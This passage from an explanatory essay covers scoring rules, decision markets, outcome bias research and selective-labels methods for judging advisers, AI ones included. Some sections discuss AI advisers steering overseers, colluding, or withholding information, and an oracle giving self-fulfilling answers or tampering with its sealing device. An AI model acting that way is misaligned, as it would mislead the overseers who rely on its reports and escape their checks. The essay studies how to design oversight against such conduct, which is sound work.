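If the overseer pays advisers in money, the possible bill grows in the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit if the chance of trying some option can get arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest using a budget to set each option's minimum chance. If the largest payment on an option would be $1 before scaling and the overseer can afford $50, that option needs at least a 2% chance. After giving each option its minimum, the overseer can give all the remaining probability to the one that looks best.

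The overseer doesn't have to fix these probabilities in advance. According to the 2014 paper, advisers need only believe that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the overseer will scale the scores correctly. An overseer who promises this but secretly always takes the best-looking option gets honest reports only until the advisers notice.

### Paying for results

An overseer who always wants to follow the advice can ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every option, and give the adviser a share of the result. If the share is 1% of a $100 gain, the adviser in the example expects 60 cents from recommending A and 10 cents from recommending B, so it recommends A. The overseer always takes A and never needs to observe what would have happened under B.

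In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much more an overseer can learn if it always follows the recommendation and can score only the forecast for that option. They find that the overseer can also sell shares at a rising price to get the adviser to reveal the recommended option's expected value.

Suppose an adviser can buy shares that each pay $1 if the option it recommends succeeds, and the price rises steadily from nothing for the first share to $1 for the hundredth. If it recommends A, which has a 60% chance of success, it buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Its 60 shares cost about $18 and pay $36 on average, for an expected profit of $18. If it recommended B, which has a 10% chance, it would stop at 10 shares and expect a profit of about 50 cents. So it recommends the better option, and the number of shares it buys shows how likely it thinks that option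 is to succeed. Unlike squared error, this arrangement earns the adviser nothing for correctly predicting that an option is sure to fail.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an overseer who wants the best option recommended can't also reward the adviser for forecasting more than that option's expected value. Rewarding an accurate forecast of, say, how widely the results might vary would make predictable options more attractive to the adviser. In their example, the best option leads to one of several equally likely outcomes and a bad option always leads to the same bad outcome. An adviser rewarded for the accuracy of the full forecast prefers the bad option. If the only results are success and failure, this limit doesn't matter, because the expected value already gives the probability of success. But a government choosing between two vaccines might want to know the chance of a rare, severe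 reaction, and it can't separately reward an honest answer to that question without distorting the recommendation.

Payments on shares must also depend on something the overseer can measure. An adviser with a share in a hospital's recorded recoveries has an incentive to recommend whatever raises that number, even if patients relapse after the hospital stops counting. When there are several advisers, none of them may profit from failure, so the overseer can't let a sceptic bet against the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that, if an adviser's information could in principle bear on anything, a scheme that strictly rewards honesty must pay that adviser on average even when the information turns out to be useless.

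Chen and colleagues had earlier shown that a recommendation scheme works only for overseers who never strictly prefer a mixture of options to the best single option. Anyone who wants the highest expected value can use such a scheme, but someone who would rather toss a coin between two equally needy patients than favour either one cannot.

### Outcomes that arrive either way

Steering is only possible when the choice determines which forecast the overseer can check. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The venue doesn't affect whether it rains, so the mayor can check the forecast afterwards whichever one he chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) extends the idea from forecasts to recommendations. If an outside event determines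 how well each option would have done, the overseer can calculate the value of the recommended option even after choosing a different one.

Boutilier is concerned that the adviser may care which option is chosen. Suppose the mayor will move the ceremony indoors if the chance of rain is at least 40%. The forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and thinks the chance is 35%. Reporting 40% raises the forecaster's expected squared error by only 0.05², or 0.0025, so even a tiny kickback for moving the ceremony indoors would make the lie worthwhile. Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to pay the forecaster the value of the lost kickback if the mayor chooses the park, so that the forecaster can concentrate on accuracy. This requires the mayor to know how much the kickback is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows this only roughly, Boutilier's method can limit how much the forecaster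 gains by lying, but cannot guarantee honesty.

For most decisions, no event like the weather shows how every option would have done. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests using a *proxy*, a piece of evidence about an option that the overseer can check without taking that option. For example, a company choosing between two products might run a small trial of one, keep the result secret, and score its advisers on their forecasts of that result. Since the score doesn't depend on which product the company launches, the company can always launch the one that looks best.

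Suppose, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, that the trial is positive two times in three if the product would succeed and one time in three if it would fail. An adviser who gives A a 60% chance of success should forecast a positive trial with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 53%. If the adviser gives B a 10% chance, the forecast for B's trial should be about 37%. The company can recover the original 60% and 10% from these forecasts. To make A look worse than B, the adviser would have to lower its forecast for A's trial by more than 16 points. If the company has tested A, that lie adds about 0.03 to the expected penalty.

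The method needs evidence that is related to the real outcome, is independent of the advisers' own evidence, and is something the advisers can't discover or influence. If the company has no such evidence, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profits, asking what that adviser has observed, and scoring the others on how well they forecast it. This fails if that adviser colludes with the others. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, agents that learned under the first version of the method performed nearly as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information.

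A weak proxy also gives the adviser weak incentives. In the example, a 50-point difference between the products becomes a 17-point difference between the trial forecasts. If an AI system has information about a product that no small trial would reveal, scoring the system on the trial gives it no reason to disclose that information.

### Advisers who cannot see each other's reports

In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) use the advisers' uncertainty about one another in place of the overseer's randomisation. They study a lender that asks people in a community which of their neighbours would repay a loan. The lender sees whether someone repays only if that person receives a loan.

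A single adviser who is scored only when a loan is made can gain by overstating the chance of repayment. Suppose the lender makes a loan if the adviser puts that chance above 60%, and scores the adviser's accuracy only if there is a loan. Under the scoring rule in York and colleagues' example, an adviser who believes the chance is 50% earns nothing by saying so, but expects about 0.48 points from reporting just over 60%. The lender can remove this incentive by giving the adviser 0.52 points whenever the report leads to no loan. But the adviser then has no reason to distinguish a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying from one with a 10% chance, since both reports earn 0.52 points.

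Having several advisers report at the same time helps with this problem. An adviser who gives a low figure doesn't know what the others will report. If they give high figures, the lender may make the loan anyway and score the low figure against the result. The reports fully determine the lender's decision, but each adviser is uncertain what it will be and so has a reason to be accurate.

If the lender can afford only a few loans, borrowers compete for them, and an adviser may again gain by favouring one borrower over another. York and colleagues handle this with a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment scheme borrowed from auctions in which people pay for the effect of their reports on everyone else. They show that honesty is then strictly best if the lender averages the reports and gives the advisers reasonably similar weights. When they wrote the paper, a first trial with 100 farmers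 in Uganda was under way.

This would probably not work with several copies of the same AI system. The method depends on each adviser being uncertain about the others' reports, and each copy might predict them almost perfectly.

Another possibility is to have two or more advisers compete directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers scores that always add up to zero, so that one adviser can gain only if another loses. The overseer takes the option with the most favourable forecast from anyone. Suppose two advisers have the same information, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither gains by steering the overseer to an easily predicted option, because both can predict it equally well. If one understates how good the best option is, the other can forecast it honestly, get the overseer to choose it, and score better on the result. The paper proves that every equilibrium,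 meaning every situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its report alone, leads to the best option. This reasoning could fail if the advisers have different information or secretly agree to share their winnings.

### Decision markets and the futarchy dispute

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations could make choices using *decision markets*. For each option, people trade contracts whose value depends on how well that option turns out. The organisation takes the option with the best forecast, pays out on its contracts, and cancels all trades in the others. *Futarchy* is Hanson's name for a form of government that would choose policies this way after voters decided which results to aim for.

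Cancelling the other trades creates the steering problem described above. The last trader can make one option look worse than it is and, when the organisation rejects it, get back any money spent doing so. Randomising the choice works here too. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that a contract on an option with a 1% chance of being tried should pay $100 for a correct forecast instead of $1. Traders pay for their contracts in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid.

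In 2025 the blogger Dynomight raised a different objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, one that applies even if every trader is honest. A market that pays out only if an organisation takes an option forecasts what will happen *given that* the organisation takes it, but the organisation wants to know what taking it would cause. These can differ because the decision often reveals something about the organisation's circumstances.

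Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble. The board knows which, but the traders don't. Next year's share price depends on the company's condition and on whether the board replaces the chief executive:

| | Keep the chief executive | Replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $100 | $105 |
| In trouble | $50 | $60 |

Suppose replacing a company's chief executive would raise the share price whether or not the company is in trouble. If traders expect the board to do it only when the company is in trouble, they will forecast $60 if the board replaces the chief executive and $100 if it doesn't. Anyone who treats the difference as the effect of the replacement will wrongly conclude that it lowers the share price by $40. Comparing people who chose to follow advice with people who didn't can mislead in the same way.

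Hanson replied that this happens when the decision makers know something that the traders don't, and that organisations can address it by letting insiders trade or by publishing what they know before deciding. In the example, once traders learn that the company is in trouble, the prices become $60 with a replacement and $50 without one, which is the true effect. An organisation can also make a small share of its decisions at random. If a coin decides, and the traders still don't know the company's condition, the prices are $82.50 and $75, and the difference of $7.50 is the average effect.

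Dynomight seems to be right about what the prices mean, and Hanson about when the difference matters. But promising to follow the prices doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose A has a 60% chance of success, B is equally likely to always work or never work, and someone will publish a test of B just before trading closes. If B fails the test, the organisation will choose A and refund anyone who bet on B. If B passes, it is certain to succeed. An early trader can therefore pay nearly $1 for a contract that returns $1 if B succeeds, even though B has only a 50% chance of working. An organisation that acted on this early price would choose B, the worse option, because the price becomes a good guide to B's effect only after the test is public.

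A public company can often share what it knows with traders, but an AI adviser's knowledge is harder to share if the AI can't explain it or has a reason to withhold it. Randomising some decisions deals with both the traders' missing information and their incentive to steer the decision, but the organisation then has to carry out some options it would rather avoid.

### A forecast that nobody reads

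Forecasts can also change events because people read them. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. In the AI safety literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to avoid this. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device then determines whether anyone may read it. Usually people can read the answer, and the oracle receives no score for accuracy. Occasionally the device seals the answer, and the overseers open and score it only after the predicted event, when it can no longer influence the outcome. Since accuracy counts only when nobody has read the answer beforehand, the oracle scores best by forecasting what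 will happen if nobody reads it.

This would help with successful warnings, such as the one about the bridge that stood because engineers closed it. An ordinary scoring rule would penalize an oracle for predicting that the bridge would fail, even though the warning was useful. This method doesn't penalize the oracle, because the engineers read its answer.

The oracle forecasts the counterfactual outcome in which it gives no advice. In the notation of *Triage Score*, this is Y(D(0)), the result of whatever the decision-maker would have done alone. It is usually not the result of a particular option. If engineers without a warning would always leave the bridge open, the sealed cases show only what happens to open bridges, so the oracle has no incentive to be accurate about closing or reinforcing the bridge. To ask about those options, the overseers would have to try each of them in some of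 the sealed cases, so every option would again need some chance of being chosen.

The device must also actually seal some answers. If it seals one in a hundred, the overseers need about 10,000 questions to collect 100 scores, and they will go without about 100 answers they wanted, one of which might be the warning about the bridge. The oracle must be unable to influence the device or leak a sealed answer, since a forecast that somebody has read could again help bring about the event it predicts.

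## How people judge decisions when they know the result

The overseers in the examples so far have given each result the right weight, which real people find hard to do. In experiments and in professional sport, people often reward or punish luck as if it were skill, and they do much the same when the advice comes from an algorithm. The best argument for judging by results is that a result can be evidence about reasoning that nobody else saw.

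### Five experiments on outcome bias

In 1988, Baron and Hershey tested whether a result changes people's rating of a decision when they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. They first asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

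Each student rated both the successful and the failed version, which were far apart in the questionnaire. Across seven pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated the two equally in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design may have understated the effect.

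Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether they should consider the outcome when judging a decision. Seven said they should ignore it, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that turned out well.

A student might suspect that a physician knows more than a short description reveals. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. Forty students rated choices from −30 to 30. In one set of cases, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300:

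| His choice | The result | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |

In the last two rows the man received $200 either way, but students rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost. Knowing the counterfactual outcome misled them, because it too depended on luck. Across all the gambles in the experiment, winning raised the rating of a risky choice by about 10 points, and knowing that the gamble would have lost raised the rating of a safe choice by about 5.

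The bias also affected whom students would trust in future. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey explained that the physician only made the decision, that hospital staff carried it out, and that the physician knew nothing more than the students did. A bad result still slightly lowered the students' predictions of the physician's future competence, by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, even after Baron and Hershey left out everyone who thought the result should count. Some students who defended using the result seemed to think of luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

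In the last experiment, students preferred the worse decision-maker. Each of 111 students imagined a partner choosing a deck of cards, with $20 for both of them if the next card was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black. The other was a "mystery deck" in unknown proportions. In one version, the partner drew a red card from the mystery deck, put it back, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. The switch was a mistake, because drawing a red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black. In another version, the partner drew a black card, switched for good reason and lost again. After reading about the winner, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. After reading about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

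Baron and Hershey suspected that knowing the result draws people's attention to the arguments that fit it. A death during surgery, for example, would make the risk of death seem a stronger reason against operating. They asked students to rate the importance of each argument and found this pattern for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about tests. This shift in attention explains at most part of the bias.

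### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with *hindsight bias*, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. Fischhoff described a situation to people and asked how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to estimate what people who didn't know would say. Those he had told gave the actual outcome a higher probability than people who didn't know.

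A reviewer who learns that the man in the bypass case died shows hindsight bias if they decide that the risk must have looked more like 20% than 8%. They show outcome bias if they accept that the risk was 8% and still think less of the decision because he died. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to separate these mistakes, but a reviewer can easily make both at once. A hospital can guard against hindsight bias by recording the estimated risk before each operation. The record won't prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students were told the risk was 8% and still judged the decision more harshly when the man died.

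In real reviews, it can be hard to tell hindsight bias or outcome bias from reasonable judgment. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 study in which Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses to judge other nurses' mistakes, such as leaving a bed rail down. Knowing whether the patient had fallen out of bed affected both how likely the nurses thought a fall had been and how responsible they held their colleague. But a fall is also some evidence that the patient was confused or restless, which the colleague could have noticed even though the description didn't mention it.

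### A larger replication, and expert judges

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. This time each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer. Real reviewers can't do so either.

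| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Aiyer and colleagues calculate that the corresponding effects in 1988 were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, though they warn against comparing the two designs closely. Their study had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

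The participants' beliefs were very different from those of the students in 1988. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said they should not, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. So most people in the replication judged by the result because they thought it was right to do so. Getting them to stop would require persuading them that it is wrong, as well as reminding them not to do it.

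Knowing the result also affects how experts judge decisions. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

### Luck in professional sport

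Professional coaches have more at stake than someone reviewing a written case, so they have good reason to learn the right lesson from each game. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) compared what American football coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses, and its journal version did the same for basketball. In both sports, coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win.

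*The Blame Game*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by one of the three economists, reports that National Basketball Association coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, in data from more than 20,000 games. Yet teams that lost by one point had nearly the same record as teams that won by one point, both over the five games before and over the five games after. A coach could therefore learn almost nothing from a narrow loss about how good the team was.

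Opponents' free throws give a cleaner measure of luck, because a coach has almost no control over them. On 24 February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of their 22 free throws and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. If both teams had shot at the usual rate of 75%, the Pistons would have done about 10 points better relative to the Clippers, and they lost by six. Betting markets can't predict this kind of luck, and coaches shouldn't react to it, but they do very slightly. If the opponents make 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach is about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game.

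According to BYU, the university where the three economists worked, these hasty changes make a team lose about one extra game per season. In *Replication*, Meier, Flepp and Franck found the same jump in line-up changes after narrow losses. However, the owners may be the biased ones rather than the coaches. NBA teams often fire coaches who lose, so a coach who changes the line-up after an unlucky defeat may be responding sensibly to owners who judge by results.

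Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, found a similar test in association football. A shot that hits the post bounces into the goal or back into play almost at random. They describe in The Conversation collecting more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, 10,679 of which bounced away. They compared the players who scored with players who shot from a similar place and did not score.

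The two groups performed equally well on average, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page was a professor. But journalists and fans rated the lucky scorers higher, and managers gave them significantly more playing time in the next match. Journalists might reasonably be rating a player's contribution to the score, luck included. The extra playing time is harder to justify, because a manager picking the next team needs to predict how well each player will play, and a lucky bounce doesn't help with that. Lucky goals helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. An overseer could make the same mistake with a new AI adviser by giving it more responsibility after a lucky success.

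### Trust in algorithms after good and bad results

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, found outcome bias whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision, even though an algorithm has no reputation or feelings that might sway the judgment. In their experiment, one participant entrusted a risky investment to another, the agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. The result heavily influenced these evaluations in both cases. Agents did not use the algorithm more, or take different risks, when they knew that their evaluator would see the result first, so they don't seem to have used the algorithm to avoid blame.

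A person who makes the final choice can also blame an adviser for their own part in the result. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. For each pair:

1. The participant picked the picture they remembered.
2. An automated aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, recommended one of the two.
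3. The participant made a final choice and learned whether it was correct.
4. The participant rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

Because there were only two pictures to choose from, participants who learned whether their final choice was correct also learned whether the aid was. When the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, trust in the aid fell by an average of 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's answer and ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 points if the participant ignored the aid and ended up right (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that does no harm.

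That conclusion is plausible, but the participants chose when to follow the aid. People who trust an aid more are more likely to follow it and have more trust to lose, which could explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues also found no matching effect for good advice. When the participant was wrong at first and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if the participant followed the aid and by 1.6 if not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

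Trust also rose more when the aid corrected a participant's mistake than when it agreed with a correct answer (1.9 points versus 1.2). Yang and colleagues count this as another bias, but it could equally be reasonable, since an aid that is right when its user is wrong is more useful than one that only agrees.

The problem gets worse when a result follows a long series of decisions involving several advisers. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed 26 people playing a naval battle game that lasted up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend their carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The final score depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time,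 but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them early and together.

After a bad game, players often delayed their attack but left their defence unchanged, even though defence mattered much more. After a good game, they mostly kept the same attack timing. Parakh and Feigh infer that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, for their losses. They acknowledge that they identified the best strategy from the scores in these games rather than by proof, and that they haven't yet analysed what players said about the two advisers. Difficulty also varied between games, so players may sometimes have been adapting to a new opponent rather than misreading the last result.

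### Blame for following or overruling an algorithm

If people judge by results, decision-makers may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. Some legal scholars fear that this will make judges defer to algorithms. A judge who released a defendant against an algorithm's advice would take all the blame for a later crime, while one who followed the advice could cite it in their defense.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this on about 2,800 Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. The judge decided alone in some versions, while in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

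Respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. Overruling the algorithm raised blame by 6%, which was not significantly different from the increase for agreeing. In a second study, with 1,423 people, blame did not differ significantly from that for a judge deciding alone, whether the judge agreed with the algorithm or overruled it. Respondents also differed in how much they blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm. Those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least.

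Every version of the story ended with a death, so these studies can't show how much the result itself mattered. They show only that, after a terrible result, the algorithm's advice made little difference to how much people blamed the judge. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if the recommendation had also been lenient. If so, the fear of being judged by results changed their decisions, even though the public may not have blamed them any less.

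### When a bad result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a result is a legitimate clue when the reasoning is hidden, and Bayes' rule gives the right size for the adjustment. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are careless and succeed 60% of the time. An overseer who knows nothing else about an adviser sees one piece of advice fail:

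P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 33%

The failure lowers the chance that the adviser is careful from 50% to 33%, so it is worth taking into account but doesn't prove that the adviser is careless.

By the same rule, a success raises the chance only to 57%. When success is the usual result, a failure is more informative than a success, so it should change the overseer's mind more. People in Yang and colleagues' experiment lost more trust after wrong advice than they gained after right advice, which is not in itself irrational.

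The calculation works because, given what the overseer knows, careless advisers fail more often than careful ones. This stops being true if the overseer already knows everything relevant that the adviser knew. A bypass operation with an 8% risk of death kills 8% of patients whether a careful or a careless physician recommended it, as long as somebody else operates. A death is therefore equally likely under both, and the overseer should stay at 50%. The same is true of a roulette spin or a ball bouncing off the post, so the Bayesian defence doesn't justify how the students rated gambles or how the managers rewarded lucky goals.

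The defence may explain part of the replication's results. Failure lowered the rating of the physician's decision by 1.36 points and the rating of the patient's decision by 0.86. Participants may have suspected that the physician had overlooked something, but they had less reason to suspect this of a patient with no medical training.

Many cases lie in between, because the overseer sees some of the reasoning. If an overseer has read the adviser's analysis and is 95% sure it was careful, a failure should lower that confidence only to about 90%. The more an overseer can learn from the reasoning, the less the result should matter. A reviewer can also read the reasoning before learning the result. When nobody can follow an AI adviser's reasoning, the overseer is closer to the 50% case and has more reason to take a failure seriously.

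Even when an adviser's reasoning is hidden, success rates are a fair measure of care only if they describe comparable cases. Suppose careful advisers take on the hardest cases and succeed 60% of the time, while careless ones keep to easy cases and succeed 80% of the time. If an adviser is equally likely to be either kind, one failure raises the chance that the adviser is careful from 50% to 67%. Several failures count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. An overseer learns little more from five investments that fail in the same market crash than from one.

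It can make sense for an overseer to pay an adviser by results even when results are a poor way to judge the adviser, because the overseer can pay for a lucky success without concluding that the adviser is skilled. But Gauriot and Page cite the informativeness principle from economics, under which a reward should depend only on things that give information about what the person did. Giving a player more playing time because a ball happened to bounce in violates this principle.

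A failure that makes the news, like the Cruise robotaxi accident, is also weaker evidence than one an overseer finds by picking a case at random. In the first example, an adviser with 100 clients will have about 20 failures if careful and about 40 if careless, so a journalist who searches for a failure will find one either way. If an AI system advises millions of people, a journalist will almost always find a failure, so the overseer needs to know both the number of failures and the total number of cases.

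## Evidence from records of past decisions

Courts, hospitals and lenders keep records of millions of decisions, so an overseer can count all the cases, not only the failures that make the news. But the people who made those decisions also determined, usually unintentionally, which results could be recorded.

Bail is the standard example. After an arrest, a judge may release the defendant until the trial or keep them in jail. Some released defendants fail to return to court. A defendant in jail can't fail to return, so the court never learns what they would have done if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for the outcome that a model learns to predict.)

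*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for cases that officials chose to investigate. Medical researchers have long used the term *verification bias* for a closely related problem, which arises when doctors order the definitive test for only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of the resulting errors back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Even a randomised trial of advice can have this gap. In a trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, nobody saw what defendants who received cash bail would have done without it, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes as the key challenge.

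### Why an algorithm can't simply be scored on the released

Suppose 100 defendants have identical case files. Half of them have a relative in the courtroom, which the judge notices but nobody records. The judge releases those 50, and 5 of them (10%) fail to return. The judge detains the other 50, of whom 20 would have failed to return.

An algorithm trained on this record will predict a 10% risk for everyone with this paperwork. If an overseer tests it on other defendants whom the same judge released, about 10% of them will fail to return, and the algorithm will look accurate. But if the court follows it and releases all 100, 25 will fail to return. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that such a model estimates the risk among people whom a human had already selected, while people think it estimates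 the risk for everyone.

An overseer can use the record to test an algorithm that is stricter than the judge, but not one that is more lenient. If the judge released someone whom the algorithm would have detained, the overseer can look up what happened after the release. The record has no such outcome for people whom the judge detained and the algorithm would have released.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

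Suppose judges A and B each hear 100 cases. Judge A releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return. Judge B is stricter and releases 70, of whom 10 fail to return. To compare an algorithm with Judge B, the overseer does the following:

1. Take the 90 people Judge A released. The record shows what every one of them did.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk without access to the outcomes.
3. On paper, detain the 20 it ranks as riskiest. That leaves 70 released, the same as Judge B.
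4. Look up how many of those 70 failed to return.

If 11 of the 20 riskiest had failed to return, the results would be:

| | Released | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 |
| Judge B | 70 | 10 |
| Judge A's releases, minus the algorithm's 20 | 70 | 7 |

Judge B detained 20 more people than Judge A and had 8 fewer failures. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm would have had 11 fewer failures than Judge A. The overseer never had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. Judge B may have noticed relatives in the courtroom, but any benefit from noticing them is already included in Judge B's results.

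The comparison assumes that the two judges' cases are alike, as they would be if the court assigned cases at random. If Judge A hears mostly shoplifting cases and Judge B mostly robberies, the difference between 7 and 10 could come from the cases rather than the algorithm. Chance could also produce the difference. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an overseer would need about 1,350 cases from each judge to reliably detect a true difference between 10% and 7%.

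The last row of the table also reflects Judge A's decisions, not just the algorithm's. Judge A had already detained 10 people, perhaps for good reasons that were never recorded, and the algorithm's result benefits from those decisions. If the algorithm would have released some of those 10, contraction can't show what would have happened. It also can't test any release rate above Judge A's 90%.

### The New York bail study

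Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied these ideas to cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm combined many small decision trees and used only information that judges had at the bail hearing. In one simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing any more people. Alternatively, it cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. (The study's main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court.)

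To get these figures, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on released defendants who looked similar. This step went wrong in the example of the relatives in the courtroom. They therefore also used contraction, which was possible because the city's courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and again found that the algorithm ranked risk better than the judges did.

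A judge may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't account for. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two children may have judged the risk correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, and reported that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for aims that researchers can measure, but it doesn't answer the objection in general, because the record leaves out facts such as the defendant's two children.

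*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with much simpler methods. In its data, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% failed to appear. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some statistical rule would have released more people with fewer failures to appear. The judges also seemed inconsistent. They released about half of the young defendants who had missed court four or more times, and about half of the older defendants who had missed it once. But the comparison between judges and rules, too, partly depends on a model's estimates of what people would have done if the judge had released them.

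The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked a more cautious question about New York's judges, which was how many make mistakes that no reasonable set of aims could explain. He found that at least 20% make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That is much less than "nearly every judge", and it is probably the safer conclusion, since it doesn't assume that a judge's only aim was the one set for the algorithm.

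### What lenient and strict judges reveal

Judges differ a lot in how they decide similar cases. The economist Emily Leslie and her co-authors describe a 1932 study from New Jersey in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to him, and the most lenient 33.6%. Economists use such differences to estimate how a decision affects people, in studies known as *leniency designs*.

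Suppose 54 of Judge A's 100 defendants have a job a year later, and 50 of Judge B's do. Judge A released 20 more people. If the judges affected employment only through release, those 20 releases produced 4 extra jobs, so release raised the chance of having a job by 4/20, or 20 percentage points.

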